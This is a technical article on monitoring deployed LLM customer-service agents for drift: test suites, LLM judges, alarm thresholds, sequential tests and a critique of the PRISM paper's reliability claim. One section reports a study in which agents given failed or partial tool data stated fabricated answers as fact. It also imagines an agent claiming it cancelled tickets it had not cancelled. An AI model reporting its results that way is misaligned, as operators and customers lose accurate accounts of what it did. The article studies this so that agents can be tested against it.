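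Operators reported that the generated cases covered 91% of the scenarios they would have written themselves. That is a useful saving of labour, but it compares the tests only with what the operators could imagine. Failures that have already happened are a better source of surprises. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and including cases where the agent should *not* act, since a suite that only rewards cancelling will favour an agent that cancels too readily. Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift* adds 20 to 30 "canary" cases so basic that any failure means something has seriously broken. (These are test tasks, unlike the canary releases of web services.)

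A single pass rate for the whole suite can hide a serious decline. Suppose the airline has 100 tests, ten of them on identity checks. Yesterday the agent passed all ten and 80 of the other 90, for a score of 90%. Today it passed six of the ten and 85 of the other 90, so the score rose to 91% even though the agent skipped the identity check in four tests.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) avoids this by grouping tests by the risk they cover and giving each group its own limit, called a production contract. In its coding assistant example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured output must be valid every time, and the security tests allow no violations. *CASPER* (2026) makes a related case for tracking groups of similar tests, because one test is too fine a unit and the overall score is too coarse.

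Large test suites are expensive to run every day, so operators often cut them down. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied 574 past runs of a benchmark for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A method that chose each question based on earlier answers needed only 200 questions, 38.5% of the full set, to come within about one percentage point of the full score on average. They still deployed fixed subsets, balanced by difficulty, because those were simpler to operate. For the airline, such a subset would be safe only if someone made sure it kept the identity tests, because a sample that reproduces the overall score well can still leave out the one test that covers a rare and costly failure.

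### Running and grading the conversations

At the scheduled time, a simulator sends the first scripted message to the endpoint with the agent's current system prompt. When the model calls a tool, the simulator intercepts the call and returns a mock response, so the test doesn't change any real bookings. The simulator continues through the script message by message, then saves the full transcript, including tool calls and transfers.

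PRISM's scripted customer doesn't react to what the agent says. If the agent asks for an email address before the booking reference, the script supplies the reference anyway, and the conversation may go wrong even though a real customer would have handled the question. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a second language model plays the customer. The paper's 500 scenarios come from workflows in real support calls at Dialpad, a telephone-software company. This customer can answer whatever the agent asks, but its replies vary from run to run, which makes daily results harder to compare.

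A grader then checks each transcript. PRISM uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work against written criteria. A test passes only if the transcript meets every criterion. Under its instructions, the judge counts a tool call only if it appears in the log, whatever the agent told the customer.

A search of the log could check that criterion without a judge, but code can't check every criterion. In the Dialpad study, a rule-based checker tested whether the agent had called the required tools and ended the conversation, and it passed 90.6% of GPT-5.4's conversations. Five LLM judges, which also assessed whether the agent had followed the workflow and solved the problem, passed 45.0% on average. Their individual pass rates for the same conversations ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%, so an operator who changes the judge has to measure the baseline again.

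Judges also grade the same material inconsistently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of PRISM's judge, had a flip rate of 7.9% across repeated gradings, even at temperature zero. Operators can estimate and correct for such errors with a human-graded sample.

Sources differ on whether a grader should check the order of steps. PRISM does so routinely. Anthropic warns that such checks are often brittle, because agents find valid routes the test's designer did not foresee, and generally prefers to grade the result. Both approaches can be right, depending on the task. The order is part of the result for the airline's identity check, but it shouldn't matter whether the agent looks up the weather before the fare.

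### The baseline and the alarm rule

The operator now compares the day's results with a baseline, the results from a version known to work well. PRISM deploys a prompt only after it has passed its tests, so the baseline is simple. Any test that used to pass and now fails counts as a drift event and raises an alarm.

This rule is sensitive, but it works only if the tests rarely fail by chance. If each of 52 tests failed at random 1% of the time, 41% of daily runs would raise a false alarm. Microsoft suggests first measuring how much the score varies between identical runs. If it varies by about one percentage point, the alarm threshold could be a drop of two points overall, or five points for any one type of request. Those thresholds suit Microsoft's example of 400 tests better than a typical PRISM suite, where one failure lowers the score by 1.9 points.

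*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to tell whether an agent has regressed. An agent has regressed if its probability of passing has fallen by more than a margin chosen beforehand. If the verdict is inconclusive, the operator runs the test more times. The number of runs needed grows quickly as the decline gets smaller. For the airline, a reasonable rule would be to repeat every failed test several times the same morning, page an engineer if an identity test keeps failing, and open a ticket for the rest.

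Pass rates can also stay level while the agent starts to treat particular customers differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, offer a measure for this. Their paper is mainly a conceptual proposal for weighing a system's usefulness against its costs and risks, and it reports no experiment, but the drift statistic in it is easy to apply. The operator gives the same requests to two successive versions and records the type of outcome for each, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a human. The statistic is the share of requests whose outcome type differs:

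*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is version *t*'s outcome for it. Suppose the airline tests 200 requests, and both versions hand 30 of them to a human. But 12 of the requests that used to go to a human now lead to an automatic cancellation, and 12 that used to lead to an automatic cancellation now go to a human. *D* is 24/200, or 12%, and the airline has 24 transcripts to read.

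As Abbas and colleagues note, a changed outcome may be an improvement, and the statistic misses any change within the same type of outcome, such as a refund of $400 instead of $40. The statistic also picks up random variation. An agent that passes a borderline request to a human half the time will produce different outcomes for that request in half of all pairs of runs. The airline should therefore first compute *D* for two runs of the *same* version. A later *D* of 12% probably reflects a real change if this baseline is 2%, but probably doesn't if the baseline is 11%.

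### Runs after a change and runs by the clock

Many teams run their suite whenever they change something. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, draws on experience with a help assistant in clinical-research software and recommends a frozen suite, a compact set of cases from core workflows and earlier failures that stays the same across versions. It runs after any change to the model, provider, prompts, retrieval method or documents. Larger changes call for more testing, so a new provider would trigger the full suite plus deliberate attacks on the system, while a small prompt edit might need only part of the suite. Zhou has not evaluated the framework empirically, but as with ordinary software, a run before release can stop a bad version from reaching any customer, and if the run fails, the engineers know what they just changed.

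Testing after each change only works for changes the operator knows about. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 came with no announcement, and a company that tested only after its own releases might have had no reason to run a test for weeks. *Evaluating AI Agents*, a Microsoft guide (aprilk, 2026), recommends scheduled runs alongside those triggered by code changes, because quality can fall when models or users change. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* likewise has the suite run on a schedule and after any change to the agent's configuration.

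Chishti and colleagues may have seen such a change when they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the public website. Database code from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, while Sonnet 4.5's results were stable across both days. They suspect an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so chance explains the result about as well.

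Their framework includes a "compatibility gate", which blocks a model update until it meets the production contract. Neither this gate nor a canary release protects against a change that the provider makes behind the endpoint. By the time a scheduled run fails, customers have been using the new behaviour for up to a day. The operator can then only respond, for example by adapting the prompt or switching to a fallback.

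Scheduled runs also narrow down the possible causes of a lower score. If the airline hasn't changed its harness or tests, and the runs use mocks instead of its real tools, the drop can come only from the provider's service, the judge or chance.

A suite that runs at six every morning can miss problems that peak at other times. Anthropic's routing error, for example, was worst during a single hour. Spreading the same 52 tests over the day would cover more conditions for the same money, but the airline would wait longer for a complete set of results. A compromise is to run the canary cases every hour and everything else once a day.

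### Three weeks of PRISM

Before PRISM monitors an agent, it tries to fix the prompt. The draft prompts for the 35 agents failed many tests, and Chaitanya and Gundakaram sorted those failures into four classes:

| Failure class | Share of initial failures | What it would look like at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped tool call | 34% | The agent cancels without calling the verification tool |
| Collapsed steps | 28% | It transfers the customer to a human without trying to help first |
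| Rule violation | 22% | It tells the customer the name of an internal variable |
| Reordered steps | 16% | It asks why the customer is cancelling before checking whether the fare allows it |

All four can be silent failures, but the shares are for first drafts of prompts, not for agents that had worked and then got worse. A change made by the provider might produce quite a different mix of failures.

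The repair loop begins when a test fails. A language model reads the prompt, the failed transcripts, the judge's reasons and the platform's guidelines, then identifies the passage responsible and rewrites it. The passage is typically 20 to 50 lines. The suite then runs again, and the loop stops when every test passes or after a set number of rounds, normally ten. In early trials the model rewrote the whole prompt each time, which often fixed the failing tests and broke others. Suites with fewer than 30 tests needed 4.2 rounds on average, and those with 30 to 60 needed 6.7. Chaitanya and Gundakaram report that the median time to get a prompt to pass its tests fell from 2.1 days of manual work to 27 minutes.

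After deployment, the suite ran daily for 21 days, for a total of 35 × 21 = 735 runs. Of these, 728 found no failure. The other seven, spread over four agents, found what the paper calls behavioural regressions. Each time, the repair loop produced a patch for the operator to review, and the paper counts all seven as repaired within 24 hours. From this it concludes that PRISM "achieves 99% production reliability" and catches drift that operators would otherwise learn about only from users.

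The 99% is the share of simulated runs in which every test passed (728 of 735). Nobody measured the share of live conversations that the agents handled correctly. An agent could mishandle one live conversation in ten and still pass every test every day, if those customers wanted something the tests did not include. PRISM also repairs the prompt with the same tests it later uses to measure reliability. Separate tests, not used in repairs, would give a fairer estimate.

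The paper defines a drift detection rate, the proportion of actual drift events that PRISM identifies within 24 hours, but gives no value for it. The researchers couldn't compute one because they had no independent count of drift events, including those PRISM missed. Seven detections could be out of seven events or 70. The 24-hour figure follows from the daily schedule and applies only to declines that make a test fail on the first run.

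The seven failures may not reflect real changes, either. At 52.5 tests per agent, the suites contained about 1,836 tests, so PRISM ran about 38,556 test conversations in three weeks. A random failure rate of 1.8 in 10,000 would be enough to produce about seven failures. Chaitanya and Gundakaram count sampling variation as a cause of drift, so a chance failure is a drift event by their definition, but for an operator it is a false alarm because nothing has changed.

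The failures clustered in a few agents, which is evidence against pure chance. If every test had been equally likely to fail, seven failures would have fallen on four or fewer agents only about 2% of the time. But a few borderline tests would explain the clustering as well as drift does. Four tests that each failed 8% of the time would produce about seven failures in 21 days, all in four agents or fewer. Repeating the failed tests would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, because a test that normally fails 8% of the time would fail three repeats in a row only about once in 2,000 attempts. The paper does not report any such repeats or how many tests failed in each of the seven runs.

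The repair record doesn't settle the matter either. A borderline test passes 92% of the time regardless of any changes, so almost any edit to the prompt would appear to fix it. In that case the operator has changed 20 to 50 lines of a working prompt for no reason. If the fault was real but was the provider's, the patch may become unnecessary, or even harmful, once the provider corrects it.

The reported 728 clean runs are also hard to reconcile with the optimisation results. The paper states that 97% of the 35 agents, or 34, reached a perfect score during optimisation, so one did not. If that agent had even one test that failed every day, it alone would account for 21 failing runs and leave at most 714 clean ones. The breakdown by suite size widens the mismatch. Its success rates of 97% for medium-sized suites and 89% for large ones imply at least one such agent in each group, which on the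 same assumption means at least 42 failing runs.

This could have an innocent explanation. PRISM optimises prompts at temperature 0.3, to expose weaknesses, but evaluates them at zero, where a test that kept failing during optimisation may pass. Operators may have deleted tests that never passed. Or the daily count may include only tests that had passed before, so a "clean" run could still contain known failures. Without knowing which explanation applies, a reader can't take the 99% to mean that an agent passed every test on 99% of days.

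The claim about users has no comparison to support it, because no group of agents went without PRISM and the paper gives no complaint dates for the seven faults. Yellow.ai could have searched the live conversations from those days for the same mistakes to see whether the faults were real and whether any customer noticed.

One company also used GPT-4.1 by default to write the tests, play the agent, grade the transcript and repair the prompt. If the model misinterprets a requirement, the same error may appear in the test, the agent's behavior and the grade. And if OpenAI changes the model, the judge changes along with the agent, so a decline could go unnoticed. Using a judge from another provider would reduce this risk.

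PRISM shows that daily runs are practical. One person could easily review seven alarms in three weeks across 35 agents, and the low count means that the tests must have been very stable. Such stability isn't guaranteed, since results can vary between identical runs even at temperature zero, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) also found. How much PRISM misses is still unknown. An operator can investigate this by planting faults, for instance by deleting the verification rule from a copy of the prompt and checking whether the suite fails. Bhardwaj defines a set of such changes to prompts, tools, models and the text the model can see.

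### How suites go stale

Keeping the test suite unchanged makes results comparable over months, but customer requests and company policy change. After launch, users begin to ask for things nobody tested, such as partial refunds in aprilk's example of a refund agent. If the airline extends its free-cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours, a test that expects a refusal at 30 hours will fail an agent that is now correct or, worse, pass one that still follows the old policy.

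Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should nearly always pass. Capability tasks become regression tests once the agent masters them. A suite with a 100% pass rate can still detect a decline but cannot measure improvement, and a team that watches only the score may mistake a perfect score for evidence that customers are well served.

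Maintaining the test suite is mostly routine work. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends recording every change to a test, adding new cases as usage shifts, checking reference answers periodically and retiring tests that may have entered a model's training data. However, each repair makes changes in the score harder to interpret. If the airline replaces ten of its 52 tests on the day the score falls, it can't tell whether the agent or the new tests caused the drop.

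Abbas and colleagues suggest keeping two sets, a persistent one for comparison and a fresh one that reflects current conditions. The airline could keep its 52 tests unchanged and draw 20 new ones each month from recent conversations. A lower score on the old set points to a change in the agent. If the score falls only on the new set, customers are probably bringing requests the agent was never good at. When the airline has to revise the old set, it can run the original and revised versions on the same day and use the revised version's score as the next baseline.

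### Tool failures that mocks hide

Mocks keep test runs away from real bookings and make failures easier to reproduce. But they respond as if the real tools work. Chaitanya and Gundakaram acknowledge that PRISM does not test intermittent failures or unexpected data unless someone has written them into the mock responses.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured what agents do in those cases. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in nine ways. Over 2,100 runs, the agents recovered and answered correctly between 19% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% of runs, they stated a wrong answer as fact.

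The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool refused access, the agents usually reported that they could not finish, and gave a confident wrong answer in 15% of runs. When a tool returned part of the data as if it were complete, they gave confident wrong answers in 38% of runs. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Agents rarely questioned partial or garbled data, and in 91% of the runs where a tool returned it, they repeated the call at most once. Stronger models may do better, though even the most careful of the four models fabricated an answer in 27% of its runs with partial data.

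The same could happen at the airline if the lookup returned only one of two passengers on a booking. The agent might cancel one ticket and tell the customer it had cancelled both. A mock that always returns both passengers would never reveal this. A daily run can test for it by adding mocks that return incomplete lists, old values and timeouts, and requiring the agent to notice. Laskar and colleagues have a language model generate tool responses that fit the history of each conversation, with failures the tester can switch on.

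Generated tool responses introduce errors. In *Gecko* (2026), an LLM judge recognised 96.7% of successful tasks when agents used real tools and 91.3% when they used simulated ones, so simulation would add some false alarms. The judge recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases.

Even a well-designed mock cannot reveal a fault in the tool it replaces. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, demonstrate this with six recorded incidents, including a trading agent that read a request for about $1,000 of shares as an order for 1,000 shares, worth some $190,000. They fixed the tool in each case so that it would block the action, then made 192 small changes to the code of the fixed tools and checked which changes a test would detect. With every tool and model response replaced by its recording, the test detected none. When the tool ran live and only the first model response came from the recording,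 the test detected 51. Most of the remaining changes could not have affected the recorded case. The incidents were small and Chawla and Koul built them themselves, but the fully recorded test would have detected none regardless, because a test cannot find a fault in code it never runs. PRISM runs the model live and replaces the tools, so it cannot find faults in tool code either.

Tools also change after someone has written the mock. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds of outside change that can break an agent's instructions, including new addresses, renamed data fields, changed login procedures and removed functions. If the airline's booking system renames its "fare_type" field, the mock will keep returning the old name, and the daily run will still pass while live cancellations fail.

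The airline can cover much of this gap with a second, smaller job. Each morning the job calls every real tool once with a dummy booking, using a test environment for any tool that changes data. It then compares the fields and formats of each reply with those in the mock. This needs no language model and costs almost nothing. A difference means that the mock is out of date, and the agent's instructions may be too. The job will not find a tool that fails only under heavy load or for one customer in a hundred. To find those faults, the airline has to look at live conversations.

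## How small a decline a scheduled run can detect, and how fast

A suite that runs every morning gives the airline a one-day detection window only for faults that make a test fail every time. If a decline just makes failures more frequent, the first three runs after it may all look normal.

Suppose the airline's agent has a 95% chance of passing each of its 52 tests, and then a change at the provider lowers that to 92%. (Fifty-two is the average suite size at Chaitanya and Gundakaram's company, but the pass rates are invented.) The agent used to fail an average of 2.6 tests a day and now fails 4.2. The airline raises an alarm when six or more tests fail.

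### How much one morning's score varies

The standard error of a pass rate is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate. For *n* independent tests that each pass with probability *p*, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 52 tests and a 95% pass rate, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, as large as the decline. On more than a third of ordinary mornings, the pass rate differs from the average by more than that. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many. Chaitanya and Gundakaram's simplest agents had 23 tests on average and their most complex had 112, which at a 95% pass rate would give standard errors of 4.5 and 2.1 points.

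Real agents vary about this much. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. Each combination of model and harness ran the whole set ten times unchanged, and the best and worst of those ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "search" in one run and "check" in the other. In the first run, it went on to look in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

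However, the formula can overstate the noise in a fixed suite because it assumes that every test is equally likely to fail. In practice, some tests nearly always pass and others nearly always fail, so they add little variation. One agent in the SWE-bench study solved 34.4% of the tasks. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that rate, but the agent's ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Measuring the spread of identical runs, as Microsoft advises, avoids this error. The figures below use the formula because it doesn't require data from repeated runs.

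### From the chance of an alarm to the delay

After the decline to 92%, the chance of six or more failures on a given morning is about 23%. If runs take place every *T* days and each detects the decline with probability *d*, the mean delay is

*T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

The decline begins at some random moment between two runs, so the first run comes *T*/2 later on average. An alarm takes 1/*d* runs on average, which adds 1/*d* − 1 intervals after the first run. For the airline, the average delay is therefore 1/0.234 − 1/2, or about 3.8 days. But in about 15% of cases, a whole week of daily runs would raise no alarm. The airline would need 12 daily runs to have a 95% chance of catching the decline.

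Larger declines show up much faster:

| Pass rate after the decline | Chance of an alarm each morning | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 9% | 10.6 days |
| 92% | 23% | 3.8 days |
| 90% | 42% | 1.9 days |
| 85% | 81% | 0.7 days |
| 80% | 96% | 0.5 days |

Bhardwaj opens his paper with an agent whose accuracy at routing support tickets drops from 93% to 71% between Monday and Wednesday, and nobody notices until customers complain. Almost any daily run would have detected that drop.

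Suppose a renamed field makes the cancellation step fail every time, and the operator treats any failure of a normally dependable test as an alarm. Then *d* is 1, and the first run that covers the step finds the fault, after half a day on average and a day at most. If a fault affects only group bookings and no test contains a group booking, *d* is 0 and the delay has no limit, even if the suite runs every hour.

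Putting an average *d* into the formula underestimates the mean delay when *d* varies between faults. Suppose half of all faults are certain to cause an alarm each day and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance is 55%, for which the formula gives a delay of 1.3 days. But the first kind takes half a day to find on average and the second takes 9.5 days, so the true mean is 5 days.

### Where to set the threshold

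The same rule also raises false alarms. When the agent is still at 95%, six or more tests fail on about 4.5% of mornings, or roughly once every three weeks. One team can tolerate that for a single agent. Across 35 agents with suites like this one, the rule raises about 1.6 false alarms a day, with at least one on four days out of five.

| Alarm at | False alarms a day, 35 agents | Chance of detecting the fall to 92% each morning | Mean delay |
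|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures | 9.2 | 61% | 1.1 days |
| 5 failures | 4.1 | 40% | 2.0 days |
| 6 failures | 1.6 | 23% | 3.8 days |
| 7 failures | 0.5 | 12% | 7.9 days |
| 8 failures | 0.1 | 5% | 18 days |

No row in this table is good. Running the suite twice a day under the same rule does not help either, because it halves the delay but doubles the false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common declines are. If one agent in 50 is in decline on a typical day, only about one alarm in ten is real under the six-failure rule. People who investigate nine false alarms for each real one will probably start to ignore alarms, as the Bigtable engineers did with their email alerts.

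The standard adjustment for many comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 35 agents below 5% a day, each agent's chance must be below 0.14%. That raises the threshold to nine failures and the mean delay to 47 days. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method that limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It lowers the threshold when several agents look bad on the same day, but it helps little when only one has declined.

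An operator with many agents can also combine their results to detect a decline they share. Suppose the provider's change lowers the pass rate of all 35 agents by three points. Their suites have 1,820 tests in total, and the combined pass rate has a standard error of half a point. The fall is about six standard errors, so the operator can see it in the first morning's total. An operator with many agents on one model should therefore look at the combined score before the individual ones, although it will not show a fault in one agent's own tools or prompt.

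### How many results a small decline takes

Statisticians plan a test around two error rates. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm, and the power is the chance of detecting a decline of a stated size. For a one-sided test, which looks only for declines, at a 5% level and 80% power, the number of results needed is approximately

*n* = (1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

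where *p*₀ is the old pass rate and *p*₁ the new one. For 95% and 92% this gives about 380 results, or a little over seven daily runs.

The calculation assumes the 95% is known exactly. If the airline has only estimated it from a sample, it needs about 830 results from before the decline and 830 from after. A long baseline removes most of this increase. With two months of daily runs as its baseline, the airline would need only a little over 400 new results.

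The SWE-bench experiments lead to similar requirements. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine full runs of each, or 4,500 attempts per agent. A one-point difference takes 36 runs of each, and a ten-point difference takes one.

In Bhardwaj's example, detecting a ten-point drop with 90% power takes about 100 runs of each scenario. For 50 scenarios that is 5,000 runs, so a single check would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Most of that cost comes from requiring a separate verdict on each scenario, and the price per run is for a complex agent on an expensive model. Bhardwaj's 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. At that price, eight runs of the airline's suite would cost about $12.

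Eight runs each morning produce 416 results. Setting the alarm at 29 failures keeps the false-alarm rate roughly the same and gives about an 80% chance of catching the decline on the first morning. This reduces the mean delay to about 18 hours. Whether that is worth eight times the testing bill depends on how much a day of delay costs the airline.

The airline could instead pool its ordinary runs over a week, at no extra cost. Under the six-failure rule, an unchanged agent sets off at least one false alarm in 27% of weeks. If the airline acts only when a week's 364 results include 26 or more failures, the false alarm rate falls to about 5% of weeks, and the airline still detects the decline in about 75% of full weeks. However, a weekly total is slow to show a large fault, because on the first morning after a change it consists mostly of earlier results. The airline can keep a high daily threshold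 for collapses alongside the weekly one for slow declines.

### Comparing each test with its own record

The total number of failures doesn't show which tests failed. A paired comparison looks only at the tests whose result changed. The psychologist Quinn McNemar described the standard version in 1947. If nothing has changed in the agent, a test is as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. Suppose five tests that passed yesterday fail today and none has gone the other way. The probability that all five changes would be failures by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If two other tests have started to pass, a split at least as bad would happen by chance 23% of the time, so the five failures are weak evidence of a decline.

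Pairing helps only if the agent tends to pass and fail the same tests each day. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, takes its methods for error bars, pairing and sample size from Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions.

Comparing one run before a change with one run after it also does not account for normal variation between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a statistical test correctly described the two runs but could not establish that the two methods differed, because nobody had measured how much each method's results varied between runs. The airline can easily fix this by comparing today's result for each test with that test's last 30 results instead of only yesterday's.

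### Tests that accumulate evidence

The rules so far either use only the current day's results or weight a whole week's results equally. Sequential tests update a score after each result and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald published the best-known one in 1945, after developing it for wartime inspection of military supplies. For the airline, the score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are at a 92% pass rate than at 95%. Each failure adds ln(0.08/0.05), or 0.47, and each pass subtracts 0.032. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the airline concludes that the agent has declined when the score reaches 2.77 and that it has not when the score falls to −1.56.

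On average, the test needs about 190 results if the agent is unchanged and 240 if it has declined, compared with 380 for the fixed sample. Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction, 78%, in his experiments. This is plausible because the test stops sooner when an agent is much better or much worse than the rates the test was set up to distinguish.

Sequential methods also allow repeated checking. If the airline ran an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate on its accumulated results every morning, the chance of at least one false alarm would climb well above 5%. pvk.ca's *testing slo type properties with the confidence sequence method* (2018) presents software that tests a service level objective, such as a 98% success rate, and can stop at any time while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit.

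Wald's test suits a single question, such as whether this morning's release is worse than the last one. For continuous monitoring, the start of the decline is unknown, and months of good results would give the agent credit that a new decline has to use up first. The British statistician E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in which the score never falls below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

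Here *x*ₜ is the number of failures on day *t*, and *k* lies between the old average and the new one. The airline could use *k* = 3.3 and raise an alarm when the score *S* reaches 10. If five tests fail on Monday, the score is 1.7. Four failures on Tuesday raise it to 2.4, two on Wednesday lower it to 1.1, and six on Thursday raise it to 3.8. By a standard approximation, this rule gives one false alarm per agent about every 1,000 days and detects the decline after 11 days on average. The nine-failure rule has the same false-alarm rate but takes 47 days.

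An even simpler method is to rerun the suite after a bad result. When six or more tests fail, the airline immediately runs the suite seven more times and alerts a person only if those reruns produce at least 28 failures in total. An unchanged agent triggers the reruns on only 4.5% of mornings, so they add about 30% to the cost.

| Alarm rule | Test conversations a day | False alarms, 35 agents | Mean delay for the fall to 92% |
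|---|---|---|---|
| 6 failures in one run | 52 | 1.6 a day | 3.8 days |
| 9 failures in one run | 52 | About 1 a month | 47 days |
| CUSUM reaches 10 | 52 | About 1 a month | 11 days |
| 6 failures, then 28 in seven reruns | 68 on average | About 1 a month | 6.5 days |
| 37 failures in eight runs | 416 | About 1 a month | 3 days |
| 29 failures in eight runs | 416 | 1.7 a day | 0.7 days |

For an operator with dozens of agents, the second look probably offers the best trade-off of these rules. None of them reliably detects a three-point decline within 24 hours with a tolerable number of false alarms.

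All of these figures assume that results are independent and that the old pass rate is correct. Pan and colleagues warn that independence is doubtful. If the provider's servers are overloaded on some mornings, several tests may fail together, and mornings with many failures will be more common than the formula predicts. CUSUM is particularly sensitive to a wrong baseline. If the agent's true pass rate was 94% all along, the rule above would raise a false alarm roughly every three months instead of every three years.

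Pass or fail is also a crude measurement. Bhardwaj reduces each run to a few numbers describing its tool use, reasoning and output, and reports that comparing these numbers detected 86% of the changes in an experiment where pass rates detected none. But an agent can change its behavior without getting worse, so an alarm of this kind gives the operator a reason to read some transcripts but doesn't show that customers are receiving worse service.

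### Success on every attempt

An average pass rate can also hide how an agent's failures are distributed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. The more optimistic pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. If a test passed in *c* of *m* runs, its estimated pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *m*. A test that passed eight times in ten has an estimated pass^3 of 56/120, or 47%. The suite's pass^k is the average over its tests.

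An agent can solve far more tasks at least once than it solves every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that an agent with a 34% pass rate solved 53% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 16% in all five. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested an agent three times on 107 planning and optimisation problems. The agent solved 47 at least once and 14 all three times. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. The paper attributes the swings to the length of the tasks, since each step depends on what the agent did before.

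For a company, pass^k is the chance that *k* customers with the same request are all served correctly. Customers normally get one attempt, so this is closer to what people mean by reliable. Benchmark publishers have started to report it. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) announced that this coding benchmark would run three trials per model and publish both pass@3 and pass^3.

Pass^k is less useful as an alarm than it appears, because it is noisier than the average pass rate. When the airline's pass rate falls from 95% to 92%, pass^3 falls from 86% to 78%. With three runs of 52 tests, that larger fall is 1.6 standard errors, compared with 1.7 for the plain average of the same 156 results. Pass^k is valuable when the pattern of failures changes. Suppose an agent that always passed the same 90% of its tests starts to pass every test 90% of the time. Its average score stays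 the same, but pass^3 falls from 90% to 73%, which would show the airline that its agent had become erratic on requests it used to handle every time.

### A public tracker of Claude Code

MarginLab, a company independent of the model providers, runs a public version of such a test. It built the test in response to Anthropic's report on the faults of August and September 2025. Every day Claude Code attempts 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems from real projects, and MarginLab publishes the pass rate for the day, week and month. MarginLab uses the ordinary Claude Code program without adding its own harness, so changes to either the model or Anthropic's harness can affect the results.

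The tracker marks a change as significant when it exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of trials. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports thresholds of 13.8 points for 50 trials in a day, 4.8 for 350 in a week and 2.3 for 1,400 in a month. For a pass rate near 55%, the binomial formula matches the daily threshold but gives 5.2 for the week and 2.6 for the month. Because the tracker's weekly and monthly thresholds are lower than these, they may raise slightly more false alarms than intended.

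MarginLab described the daily intervals as too wide to be very useful and hoped to increase the sample, but cost was the obstacle. Fifty tasks a day would cost about $100 to $150 at API prices, and MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription instead.

In late January 2026, the tracker reported a significant decline over the previous month, and the alert drew several hundred comments on Hacker News. The pass rate had fallen from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 trials. If the 58% is exact, the standard error is 1.93 points, so the fall is 2.07 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time, which is just under the usual 5% threshold for significance.

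But one commenter objected that the tracker seemed to ignore the uncertainty in the baseline, which was also a measurement. If the baseline also rested on 655 trials, the standard error of the difference is 2.74 points, the fall is 1.46 standard errors, and the probability of a change this large in either direction arising by chance rises to about 14%. Even a one-sided test for declines would give 7%. For the fall to be significant at the 5% level, the baseline would have needed about 6,000 trials, or four months of daily runs, but the published graph started on 8 January.

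The alert fails this test, but the test may be too strict. If MarginLab gave Claude Code the same 50 tasks each day, the scores should vary less than the formula predicts, as they did in the SWE-bench study. If the noise was smaller by the same proportion as in that study's example, the fall is again about two standard errors, even with a baseline of 655 trials. Bad days on Anthropic's servers would have increased the noise. The alert was therefore a reasonable basis for a closer look but weak evidence of a decline. A paired analysis of the results for each task would have been more informative.

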